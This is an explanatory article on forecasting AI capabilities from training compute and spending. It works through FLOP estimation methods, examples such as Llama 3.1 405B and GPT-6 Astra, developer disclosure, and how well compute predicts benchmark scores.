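# Forecasting AI capabilities from disclosed training compute and spending

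## What the public figures measure and how forecasts use them

Compute-based forecasting means estimating how capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems are, or will become, from the resources used to make them, mainly computation (compute) and the money that pays for it. Developers publish some of these figures in technical reports and company accounts, governments publish budgets, and outside researchers estimate much of the rest. The method is appealing because inputs become visible early. A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, according to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research institute Epoch AI. Its cost and size may therefore be public long before anyone can test the models trained there.

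Training a model means adjusting billions of internal numbers until its output on example data improves. Every adjustment requires arithmetic, which is counted in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Turning money into a capable model takes several steps, and each published figure measures only one of them.

### From money to capability

Developers spend money to buy or rent chips, which perform floating-point operations (FLOP) for weeks or months. Algorithms use this computation to train a model, and tests show what the model can do.

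In a hypothetical example, a developer rents 30,000 chips for 100 days at $2 per chip per hour, which costs $144 million. Each chip has a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second (FLOP/s), and the training run achieves a third of that peak, a share called utilisation. The chips then deliver about 9 × 10^25 FLOP, or 6 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar. Compute can't be calculated from spending alone, because the same $144 million would have bought fewer FLOP on older chips or at lower utilisation.

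The amount of training compute does not determine a model's quality either, because training methods improve. *Transformative AI and Compute*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites an estimate that the compute needed for the same result on one standard image-recognition task halved every 16 months. To compare models from different years, forecasters multiply training compute by the gain in algorithmic efficiency and call the product effective compute. A model's final test score also depends on inference compute, the computation the trained model uses to produce an answer.

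Capital expenditure, the money that companies spend on long-lived assets such as chips, buildings and power equipment, is the measure least directly tied to any particular model. Much of the resulting capacity serves other customers and other purposes. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025. A laboratory's compute bill is more closely tied to its models because it covers what one developer pays for computing in a given period, but it includes the cost of serving customers. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's bill at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million for the whole of 2023. R&D compute excludes serving customers and counts everything a laboratory uses for research and training, including experiments, synthetic data and models that it never releases. Training compute, the narrowest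 measure, is the number of FLOP used to train one model, normally counting only the final training run and not the earlier experiments and failed attempts.

### Two measures of what comes out

All these figures are input indicators, which measure what goes into AI development. Checking a forecast based on them requires an output indicator, which measures what the finished system can do. Two output measures are common in this field.

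The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines 41 benchmarks, or standard sets of test problems, into one number per model. Epoch AI fits a curve that gives a model's expected score on a benchmark as

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty and α its slope, meaning how sharply scores rise around the point where capability equals difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Epoch estimates all three quantities together from the whole table of scores, then fixes the scale by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. An improvement from 145 to 150 points raises the expected score from 48% to 72% on ARC-AGI, a benchmark with a steep slope, but only from 49% to 59% on the flatter WeirdML. The calculation uses no information about compute or release dates. That matters here, because a researcher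 who wants to know whether compute predicts capability needs a measure of capability with no compute already inside it.

The first GPT-4, released in March 2023, scores about 126 on the ECI, and Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, scores about 162. Epoch AI calculates that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models trained to reason at length before answering, compared with 6 points a year for models without such training. The forum essay *General capability* compares the index to IQ, where the spacing of the scale depends on the statistician's assumptions, so ten points near the top may not represent the same amount of ability as ten points lower down. A straight line on the ECI chart is therefore weaker evidence of steady progress than it looks.

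METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models, pays skilled professionals to complete software tasks and records how long they take. It then runs a model on the same tasks and fits a curve for the model's chance of success against the human time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the 50% time horizon is the task length at which this curve crosses 50%. METR also reports an 80% horizon. A two-hour horizon refers to two hours of human work, which the model usually finishes several times faster. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that the best models' horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster since 2024. More recent accounts put the doubling time at about four months.

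Equal multiples of time are not equal steps in difficulty, even though hours seem a more natural unit than index points. Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that difficulty for the AI barely rises between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes. Progress from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than progress from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

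The suite also ran out of hard tasks. By May 2026 METR was warning that readings above 16 hours were unreliable, and in November it published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the new version adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. Models did worse on work that required judgment. When METR asked them to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful.

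AI agents perform much worse on ordinary work, which is messier, than on test suites. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* update of November 2026 estimates that the company's agents completed 46% of real research tasks of two to four hours on their own in October, up from 23% in March. That would put the 50% horizon for real research at roughly two to four hours or less, whereas METR had estimated a horizon of about twelve hours on METR's tasks for a model released in February. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, concludes from such data that forecasts built on the METR chart greatly overstate what AI can do in practice. His objection concerns what the horizon implies about real work. Compute forecasters mainly use the horizon to compare models, and it can still serve that purpose.

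### The standard forecast

The usual compute-based forecast multiplies three growth rates, each expressed as a yearly multiple:

growth in effective compute = growth in spending × growth in FLOP per dollar × growth in algorithmic efficiency

*Transformative AI and Compute* traces this structure to a 2020 draft report by Ajeya Cotra, who asked in which year some developer could afford the final training run of a "transformative" model. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* starts from the supply of chips instead of money. It multiplies growth in chip efficiency (1.35 times a year) by growth in chip production (1.65 times a year) to estimate that the world's compute grows about 2.2 times a year.

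Current estimates for the terms come from the Epoch dashboard. The cost of training the largest models grows about 3.5-fold a year, and a dollar spent on AI chips has bought 49% more performance each year since 2023. Multiplying 3.5 by 1.49 gives 5.2, close to the fivefold yearly growth in training compute that Epoch AI reports for the period since 2020. The estimates cover different periods, so part of the agreement may be luck. Longer training runs don't need a separate term because spending already includes the cost of renting chips for longer.

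If spending quadruples each year, FLOP per dollar rises by 25% and algorithmic efficiency doubles, effective compute grows 4 × 1.25 × 2 = 10 times a year. A capability that requires 1,000 times the effective compute of today's best model would then arrive in three years. In general, the wait in years is log(R) / log(g), where R is the multiple still required and g is the yearly growth factor.

An error of a factor of two has very different effects depending on where it sits:

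| What the forecaster got wrong | True yearly growth | Years until the 1,000-fold level |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10× | 3.0 |
| Today's compute is double the published figure | 10× | 2.7 |
| Today's compute is half the published figure | 10× | 3.3 |
| Spending grows 8× a year, not 4× | 20× | 2.3 |
| Spending grows 2× a year, not 4× | 5× | 4.3 |

Doubling or halving the starting level moves the date by less than four months, because at tenfold annual growth effective compute doubles in that time. Halving the growth of spending delays the date by more than fifteen months, and the delay is longer for more distant targets, reaching two years and seven months for a level a million times today's. The starting level matters more when growth is slow. If effective compute only doubled each year, the same twofold error in the starting level would move the date by a full year.

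The example also assumes constant growth, which no one expects to last. Cotra modelled each term as growing exponentially and then levelling off, and she capped spending on one training run at about 1% of the gross domestic product of the largest economy. For the United States that is now roughly $300 billion. Anthropic's total spending on compute was running at close to $40 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026 and growing about fourfold annually, so at that pace it would pass Cotra's cap in about a year and a half. The terms also influence one another. Epoch AI argues that better algorithms tend to raise spending on compute rather than reduce it, since each dollar then buys a better model, so a forecaster who underestimates algorithmic progress may also underestimate spending.

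### The premises

To get from a published figure to a statement about capability, a forecaster has to accept three premises:

- The published figure is true and complete.
- The figure measures the input that drives capability.
- The relation between that input and capability holds over the period of the forecast.

A training compute figure can be accurate and still be a poor guide to what drives capability. A developer may report its final training run exactly, for example, while most of the improvement came from experiments that the figure leaves out. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) therefore models training compute and experimental compute separately. It plots OpenAI's total R&D compute against the METR time horizon for 2018 to 2025 and finds that the two grew at nearly the same rate. Its model implies that slower growth in compute would slow the horizon's growth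 in proportion. However, the compute series rests partly on guesses about which chips OpenAI used, their utilisation and their price. Compute and the horizon could also have risen together over those seven years because something else, such as the number of researchers, drove both.

Events at Anthropic in 2026 cast doubt on the last premise. METR spent eleven weeks investigating how the company uses AI in its own research, and The Indian Express reports the findings in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Since October 2025, the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models on the company's own version of the ECI had risen at an estimated 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster scaling of training compute had not caused the acceleration and attributed most of it to the company's use of AI. A forecaster who knew Anthropic's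 training compute exactly and applied the relation that held until 2025 would have predicted about half the progress that followed. The investigation also found three models that Anthropic had finished training between July and October 2026 but had not released, so a public list of its models was incomplete. A later section covers how well compute has predicted capability over longer periods.

### What an indicator can answer, and how it can be wrong

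People use these figures to judge how capable a developer is now, how fast it is improving, or when it will reach a given level. An indicator can be good for one of these purposes and bad for another. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple the 2025 amount. That is more than Anthropic's annualised rate of $40 billion, but Anthropic's spending is growing faster, so which company ranks first depends on whether they are compared by level or by growth.

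Predicting a date requires the level, the growth rate, and an estimate of how much effective compute the target capability needs. Developers can't disclose that requirement because nobody knows it. Cotra derived her estimate partly from comparisons with biology. In the worked example, each tenfold change in the requirement moves the date by a year.

Some of the error in the figures is random, so readings fall on both sides of the true value. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's estimate of a twelve-hour time horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. If horizons double every four months, that interval spans about fifteen months of progress, so one such reading can hardly show whether progress has sped up. Using readings from many models reduces the problem because random errors partly cancel.

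Directional error shifts readings the same way, so more data does not remove it. In March 2026 METR corrected a statistical mistake that had inflated its results. The correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and earlier models' by less (METR, 2026). For a single model, a 20% error equals only about five weeks of progress at the same doubling time. But because the newest models had the largest error, the uncorrected trend was too steep, and extending it would have predicted every future level too early.

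Published inputs have the same problem. If a developer always discloses half of its spending, an outsider will underestimate the level by half but still get the growth rate right, because the constant share cancels when one year's figure is divided by the previous year's. But if the disclosed share falls from all of the spending to half within a year, a fourfold increase in spending looks like a doubling. In the worked example, a forecaster who projected that apparent growth would expect the 1,000-fold level after 4.3 years instead of three.

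## Training compute: declared figures and outside estimates

Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* describes two ways to calculate the compute used in a training run from a few facts about the run. One counts the arithmetic that a model of that size requires. The other counts the arithmetic that the chips performed during the run.

### Counting operations

For a language model the usual formula is

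training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, and D is the number of tokens, the words and word fragments that the model reads during training. Text that the model reads twice counts twice.

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) explains where the factor of 6 comes from. To process one token, the model multiplies each parameter by an incoming value and adds the product to a running sum, which takes two operations per parameter. Training then works backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as much arithmetic, or four more operations per parameter.

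The formula is accurate only if N excludes parameters that aren't used in arithmetic. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to its database of AI models, works through the original 2017 transformer, the design behind today's language models. A layer-by-layer count gives 7.0 × 10^18 FLOP. Multiplying six by the model's 213 million parameters and its 7.5 billion tokens gives 9.6 × 10^18, which is 37% too high because 62 million of the parameters are in tables that turn words into lists of numbers. The model only looks these up. In much larger models, such tables hold a negligible share of the parameters.

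A mixture-of-experts model contains many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. The other experts do no arithmetic for that token, so N should include only the active parameters. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, counts parameters this way for Trinity Large, which has 400 billion parameters but uses only 13 billion for any one token. Over 17 trillion tokens, that gives 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Using all 400 billion parameters would overstate the model's compute by a factor of 31. Qwen3-8B has only 8 billion parameters but took more compute (1.7 × 10^24 FLOP), because its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens.

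The value of D can also be misleading, because the token count that developers publish normally covers only pre-training, the first large pass over text. It excludes post-training, including the reinforcement learning that teaches models to reason at length. Epoch AI found that compute for this later stage had grown much faster than pre-training compute and would soon make up most of the total if that trend continued. A calculation based only on pre-training tokens would then miss much of the run's compute.

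### Counting chip time

The hardware method uses the formula from the rental example in the previous section:

training compute ≈ number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × duration

Developers sometimes combine the number of chips and the training time into one figure. OpenAI reported that iGPT-L, a version of its 2020 image model ImageGPT, took roughly 2,500 chip-days to train on Nvidia's V100. Epoch AI multiplied this by the chip's peak of 125 trillion FLOP/s and an assumed utilisation of 30% to get 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

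It also had to assume a number format, because a chip works faster when it uses fewer bits for each number. NVIDIA lists the H100's peak speed as 989 trillion FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers and 1,979 trillion with 8-bit numbers, so a wrong guess about the format doubles or halves the estimate.

Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it has the data, because a hardware estimate usually depends on a guess about utilisation. It considers utilisation of 30–50% typical of large training runs, but it had estimates for only 22 models when it analysed what had driven the growth of training compute. The hardware method can capture post-training if the developer's chip-hours include it, whereas a count based on pre-training tokens always leaves it out.

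### Llama 3.1 405B calculated both ways

Meta published enough about Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, for outsiders to try both methods. Meta's paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 405 billion parameters, 15.6 trillion tokens and training compute of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Six times the parameters times the tokens is 3.79 × 10^25. The close match suggests that Meta used the same formula, in which case its declared figure doesn't independently confirm the result.

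Chip time provides a separate check on Meta's declared compute. Meta's model card, which Microsoft Azure's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B* reproduces, lists 30.84 million H100 hours for the 405B model. Utilisation ranged from 38% to 43%, depending on the stage of training. At 41%, which Meta reported for training on ordinary-length text with 16,384 chips, the hardware method gives 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP, almost a fifth more than Meta declared.

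Two omissions explain most of that gap. The utilisation figure covers only the time the chips spend training, but the chip-hours probably include time lost to faults and restarts. Meta recorded 466 interruptions in one 54-day period, although it kept the share of useful training time above 90%. If the run lost a full 10% of its time, the hardware estimate falls to 4.05 × 10^25.

The formula 6 × N × D also omits attention, the step in which a transformer compares the tokens in a text with one another. Attention adds proportionally more computation as sequences get longer. It mattered little for Kaplan and colleagues, whose models read 1,024 tokens at a time, but Llama 3.1 read 8,192 at a time for most of its training. NVIDIA counts 2.17 × 10^16 FLOP for one training sequence of this model. At 8,192 tokens per sequence, that is 9% more than the formula gives, probably because NVIDIA's count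 includes attention.

| Calculation for Llama 3.1 405B | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| 6 × N × D | 3.8 × 10^25 |
| Operation count using NVIDIA's figure | 4.1 × 10^25 |
| Chip time at 41% utilisation | 4.5 × 10^25 |
| Chip time at 41%, with a tenth of the time lost | 4.1 × 10^25 |

The corrected results agree to within about 2%, which is closer than the uncertainty in the inputs justifies. For example, Meta's chip-hours may include some post-training, and the lost time may have been less than a tenth. Even the uncorrected gap of a fifth matters little to a forecaster, because it equals less than six weeks of growth if training compute grows fivefold a year, the rate Epoch AI reports.

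Misreading the disclosure causes a larger error. The 54 days in Meta's paper are only the period for which the team classified interruptions. Dividing 30.84 million chip-hours among 16,384 chips gives a run of at least 78 days. Someone who took 54 days as the length of the run would miss almost a third of the chip time.

### Inferring compute from test scores

When a developer publishes too little for either method, Epoch AI may estimate a model's training compute from its benchmark scores. It collects models with known training compute and, for each benchmark, fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute. It then finds the compute at which the curve reaches the model's score. Epoch AI combines the results from many benchmarks, checks whether the estimates stay similar when it leaves some scores out, and takes into account what it knows about the developer's chips.

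Test scores are weaker evidence of training compute than parameters or chip-hours because they also depend on the training data and methods. Within one family of models, scores can follow compute closely. Meta predicted its 405B model's score on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, mainly from models trained with no more than 10^22 FLOP, and the prediction was only slightly too low. The relationship between scores and compute varies more across developers, so for the leading models of 2024, Epoch AI fitted its curves only to models at least roughly as efficient as the Llama 3 family.

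Suppose a developer trains a model with 10^26 FLOP, using methods three times as efficient as those used for the reference models. The model scores as well as a reference model trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP, so the curve gives an estimate of 3 × 10^26 FLOP. This is an estimate of effective compute, relative to the reference models. A forecaster who mistakes it for training compute and multiplies it by the threefold gain in algorithmic efficiency counts that gain twice and gets 9 × 10^26 FLOP.

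These estimates also make it harder to test whether compute predicts capability. If a model's compute was estimated from the curve relating compute to scores, the model will lie close to that curve however much compute its developer actually used. Including such models makes the test partly circular and makes the relation look tighter than the evidence supports. Epoch AI warns users to exclude these models from studies of the relation, and its database records the estimation method so that users can filter them out.

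### GPT-6 Astra and its 100,000 GPUs

OpenAI released its flagship model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 but disclosed only some of the figures needed to estimate its training compute by the hardware method. Axios, in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reports that OpenAI used more than 100,000 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips on which most developers train AI models, at its Stargate site in Texas. OpenAI called the training run its largest ever but did not say how long it took or what utilisation the chips achieved.

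Earlier runs suggest plausible values. Llama 3.1 405B took at least 78 days. Leaked data that Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites put GPT-4 at 90 to 100 days. Utilisation tends to suffer as runs grow: Meta's fell from 43% to 41% when it doubled the number of chips to 16,384, and Astra used at least six times as many. A range of 60 to 150 days at 20–40% utilisation is therefore reasonable. Astra's chips belong to Nvidia's Grace Blackwell generation and have a 16-bit peak of about 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s each. For exactly 100,000 of them, the training compute in FLOP would be:

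| Duration | 20% utilisation | 30% utilisation | 40% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 2.6 × 10^26 | 3.9 × 10^26 | 5.2 × 10^26 |
| 100 days | 4.3 × 10^26 | 6.5 × 10^26 | 8.6 × 10^26 |
| 150 days | 6.5 × 10^26 | 9.7 × 10^26 | 1.3 × 10^27 |

The highest value is five times the lowest, which equals a full year of growth in training compute at the recent rate.

The true range could be wider. "More than 100,000" is a minimum, and OpenAI may not have used every chip for the whole run. Training with 8-bit numbers would roughly double the peak speed. The run may also have lasted longer than 150 days. Epoch AI finds that training times for the largest language models have grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. It calculates that runs longer than about nine months are uneconomic, because a developer that waits can start with better chips and algorithms. Nine months at 40% utilisation would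 put Astra's training compute at 2.3 × 10^27 FLOP.

The chip count is still enough to show that Astra almost certainly used more than 10^26 FLOP, since at 20% utilisation the chips would pass that level in 23 days. According to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), the first model in its database above that level was Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025. Epoch AI also predicted, before Astra's release, that GPT-6 would probably need more training compute than both GPT-5 and GPT-4.5. OpenAI's statement is consistent with that prediction but doesn't show how much more Astra used. The chip count also can't show whether Astra used more compute than a rival model in the same range.

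A mistake about units can change the estimate more than all of these unknowns. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026) quotes a post in which Nvidia's chief executive described the hardware as "~100K+ Nvidia Grace Blackwell NVLink72". The magazine added the words "server racks" after the quotation. One such rack holds 72 GPUs, so 100,000 racks would contain 7.2 million GPUs and raise the estimate to between 1.9 × 10^28 and 9.3 × 10^28 FLOP, an error equal to more than two and a half years of growth.

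Other details in the article show that the figure of 100,000 racks is a mistake. The headline refers to 100,000 GPUs, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, cites "more than 100,000 GPUs". The article also mentions plans to bring 400,000 GPUs online for later models, but 100,000 racks would already hold eighteen times that many.

### How much developers disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of openness. The average score fell to 41, from 58 a year earlier. Training compute was among the subjects companies disclosed least about. Part of the fall may reflect changes to the indicators between editions, but some companies did become less open. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, gave its training compute as 6.0 × 10^23 FLOP in 2024 but disclosed no figure in 2025.

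The companies that train the largest models scored well below the leaders. IBM came first with 95 points, followed by Writer and AI21 Labs, which also sell mainly to businesses. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta were in a middle group that averaged 36, and xAI, the developer of Grok-3, tied for last with 14. These totals cover many subjects besides compute, so they don't show exactly how the companies compare on it. They do suggest that the companies whose disclosures forecasters need most disclose relatively little.

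A more recent audit of individual models, Islam and Zaman's *What Carries Forward?* (2026), checked documentation against 24 of the index's indicators. It covered 41 entries, each for one release or a group of related models, from developers that let others download their models. Only two entries met the criterion for compute used in the final training run, and only two met the one for how long development took. In 24 comparisons between successive releases in the same family, developers gained credit for disclosing compute six times and lost it ten times. OLMo 3, for example, earned credit for naming its hardware but lost the credit for final-run compute that OLMo 2 had earned.

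Newer models are therefore not reliably better documented than older ones. Over successive releases, the Chinese developer DeepSeek fell from meeting 6 of the 24 indicators to meeting 3. A loss means that the newer model's documents did not meet a requirement that the older model's had met, not that the company withdrew anything. ChatGPT drafted the scores, and both researchers then checked every one. They did not score the entries independently, so the audit doesn't measure how often two readers would have agreed.

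Some developers reported GPU-hours or a compute budget without enough detail about the method or the stage of training, and Islam and Zaman gave them no credit for disclosing final-run compute. Outsiders can often work out more than the audit's result suggests. Developers disclosed the size of the training data for 37 of the 41 entries, and anyone who downloads a model can count its parameters. The formula 6 × N × D therefore gives at least a rough estimate of pre-training compute for those 37. Developers of closed models generally publish neither number, so outsiders must rely on chip counts, leaks and test scores.

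### Epoch AI's database and its margins of error

Epoch AI collects declared figures and its own estimates in a public database of more than 3,700 models, which it updated in late November 2026. Even well-known models often lack a value for training compute. For 2023, Epoch AI had a value for 44 of the 70 notable models that involved a new training run. The database also omits undisclosed models, and it may list others only some time after their training.

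Epoch AI records the developer's own figure where one exists. It treats all number formats alike, so an 8-bit operation counts as much as a 32-bit one. A developer that switches to a shorter format can report more FLOP from the same chips, although each operation is less precise. Epoch AI lists compute for fine-tuning, which adapts an already trained model in a separate phase, in its own column. A user who wants the total may have to add it.

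Each entry carries one of three confidence labels, which correspond to 90% intervals. At fivefold annual growth, these intervals can also be expressed as time:

| Label | Possible error in either direction | Equivalent in growth | Typical basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3× | 8 months | Developer's figure, or a calculation in which only utilisation is a guess |
| Likely | 10× | 17 months | Further details missing, such as the number format |
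| Speculative | 31× | 26 months | Credible ranges for training time and hardware |

Epoch AI gives each entry a single confidence label for parameters, data and compute. The label reflects the least certain of the three, so the compute value may be more certain than the label suggests. Epoch AI rates an entry as confident when the developer has reported all three values directly, reasoning that this leaves little room for error, but the label can be too generous if the developer's figures are false or incomplete.

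Even for a model as famous as GPT-4, Epoch AI bases its compute estimate on second-hand reports of the hardware and training duration, and it gives the estimate as an example of its "speculative" category. The fivefold range for Astra looks too narrow. Even the "confident" label allows a ninefold range from lowest to highest, and an Astra estimate requires guesses about both duration and utilisation. The fivefold range covers only the variation within the chosen bounds, so a 90% interval would have to be wider.

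A wrong assumption about utilisation can also distort estimates of compute growth across many models. Epoch AI found a slight upward trend in utilisation among the 22 models with utilisation estimates. If that trend is real, a forecaster who assumes constant utilisation will slightly underestimate how fast training compute has grown.

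## How well training compute predicts capability

Even an exact figure for a model's training compute helps a forecaster only if capability follows compute closely. Epoch AI finds that general capability correlates strongly with both training compute and release date. Newer models tend to have better algorithms and data as well as more compute, so separating these influences requires comparing models from the same period or the same developer.

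### Compute and test scores across 809 models

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, made such comparisons for 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They measured capability by the score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, corrected for random guessing. They then fitted the equation

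ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β × log₁₀(training compute) + period effect + developer effect + model effect

where y is the score as a fraction. The left side is the log-odds of the score. The period effect captures methods that spread through the whole field, and the developer effect captures a company's lasting advantage over others, its "secret sauce". The model effect is whatever remains.

Tenfold more compute adds an estimated 0.79 to the log-odds of a score. That would raise a score of 30% to 49%, but a score of 80% only to 90%.

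Differences in compute explain 32% of the variation in performance across all 809 models, and 45% across the 122 models from ten major developers. Mertens and colleagues estimate the share at 80–90% at the frontier, based on splitting individual models' predicted log-odds into parts. Compute makes up 77% of the total for Llama 2 70B, the best model in their data for the first of three periods, and 88% for GPT-4.5, the best in the last.

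The two results are compatible because they measure different things. The 32% describes the scatter among all the models, many of which have almost the same compute. On the public leaderboard that supplied most of the data, 770 entries derive from 211 base models. The researchers assigned each variant the training data of its base, so compute can explain little of the difference between two variants of the same base.

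The frontier figures compare two models whose estimated compute differs by a factor of 5,000, which adds 2.9 to the log-odds. Efficiency also varies widely. Even after adjustment for developer and period, models at the 90th percentile turn compute into performance 41 times as efficiently as models at the 10th. That advantage adds 1.3 to the log-odds, more than a tenfold increase in compute would but less than a 5,000-fold one. If the regression predicts a score of 50%, actual scores of 35% and 65% are both unremarkable. Compute can therefore distinguish models that are generations apart, but it is a poor guide to which of two models with similar budgets is more capable.

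The frontier result is also less secure than the 80–90% figure suggests. Llama 2 70B was not the leading model of its time, because OpenAI had released the much stronger GPT-4 in March 2023. According to leaked data cited by Transformer, GPT-4 was trained on about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips, which at typical utilisation implies roughly 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The increase in training compute to GPT-4.5 would then be about 200-fold from GPT-4, compared with 5,000-fold from Llama 2 70B.

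The compute figure for GPT-4.5, 10^27.6 or 4 × 10^27 FLOP, is an outside estimate and looks too high. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer in 2025 that a run of 10^27 FLOP would need at least 200,000 of the roughly 500,000 GPUs that OpenAI had at the start of that year. He did not expect a new pre-training run of that size before 2027. If GPT-4.5 used a tenth of the assumed compute, compute's contribution falls from 2.9 to 2.1, which is still most of GPT-4.5's lead of 2.5 in log-odds over Llama 2 70B.

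Mertens and colleagues also repeated the analysis without such estimates. The best model is then DeepSeek V3, which exceeds Llama 2 70B by 1.8, and compute contributes 1.5 of that. However, the components they print for this comparison add up to 1.2, while the total they print is 2.5, so the check deserves less weight than the main result.

The effect of compute may also weaken as models grow. Among the major developers' models, β is only 0.47 for those with above-median compute, compared with 1.10 for those below the median. At 0.47, a 5,000-fold increase in compute would add 1.7 to the log-odds, about two thirds of the gain from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5. Both estimates of β are uncertain because each group contains only 61 models, but the lower one is more relevant to forecasters, who are usually interested in larger models.

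The data end in March 2025, and the main analysis uses a single benchmark. Repeating the analysis on a set of hard mathematics problems gave similar results at the frontier but a much wider spread in efficiency, 186-fold instead of 41-fold. More important for current forecasts, the researchers left out ten reasoning models, including OpenAI's o1, because they had no data on the compute these models use while answering. With the ten included, frontier progress depends less on training compute, although it remains the largest factor.

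### Compute and the Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index covers reasoning models too. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method behind the index and relate its scores to compute with the equation

C = k × ln(training compute) + b

where C is a model's capability and b measures the quality of the methods behind it. To find k, they compared models within each of three Llama families, whose members differ in size but share the same methods. The average is 0.168, so tenfold more compute adds 0.39 units of capability.

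On this original scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 1.81 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. The published index places them at 130 and 150, so one unit corresponds to about 24 index points, and a tenfold increase in compute corresponds to about 9. The three families, each with only four models, give values of k from 0.12 to 0.20, or 7 to 11 index points per tenfold increase in compute.

The best score on the index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. If training compute grew fivefold a year, that growth would explain about 6 of those points, and better methods would have to explain the rest.

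In practice, compute contributed even less, because the models trained with the most compute often weren't the best. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that most leading models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. One of them was OpenAI's reasoning model o3, which scores 0.91 units above GPT-4. Tripling compute adds only 0.18 units, a fifth of that gain. In the regression by Mertens and colleagues, by contrast, compute more than accounts for the gain from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5. Much of the difference arises because the first comparison ends with a reasoning model, while the regression excludes reasoning models.

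### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

Until GPT-5, OpenAI trained each numbered generation of GPT with about 100 times as much compute as the one before. Epoch AI concludes that GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, released that February. Ho and colleagues score GPT-4.5 at 2.09 and GPT-5 at 2.65, a difference about as large as a year of progress at the frontier. A forecaster who ranked the two models by training compute would therefore have put them in the wrong order. If k is 0.168, OpenAI would have needed about 28 times GPT-4.5's compute to reach GPT-5's score with GPT-4.5's methods. This estimate rises to 106 times with the lowest value of k and falls to 16 times with the highest.

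Most developers had been using about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Around September 2024, new methods of training models to reason made additional post-training far more productive. In Epoch AI's illustration, a developer spends $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training. With the new methods, the developer could get equal performance from $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training, which cuts the total cost about ninefold. Epoch AI warns that the estimate rests on limited data and that the saving depends on the benchmark.

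OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5 and gained from both the methods and the size. But experiments on larger models take more time and compute, and OpenAI lacked enough good post-training data and was under pressure from competitors. According to Transformer, You believes that OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller Claude model.

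Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, is the reverse case. Epoch AI estimates that it cost around $500 million to train, slightly more than Epoch thinks GPT-4.5 cost, and Transformer reports that xAI pre-trained it on more data than any earlier model. Yet Ho and colleagues give Grok 4 a score of 2.51, the same as o3 and lower than GPT-5.

### What the final training run leaves out

Training compute is usually measured as the sum of pre-training and post-training FLOP. This sum gives some computation the wrong weight and omits other computation.

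**Reasoning training.** A FLOP of reasoning training can improve a model much more than a FLOP of pre-training. Epoch AI compares GPT-4o with o1-high, which OpenAI probably built from GPT-4o with less than 10% additional compute. GPT-4o scored 48% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and o1-high scored 77%. Part of that gain comes from letting o1-high think longer before it answers, rather than from the additional training.

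When a developer distills a large model by training a smaller one to imitate it, the published compute figure normally covers only the smaller model's training. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97% of the larger model's performance with 3% of the training compute. Someone who saw only the 3% would greatly overestimate its developers' efficiency gains, because the result depended on an earlier, larger training run. Meta also distilled its smaller Llama 4 models from a much larger one called Behemoth.

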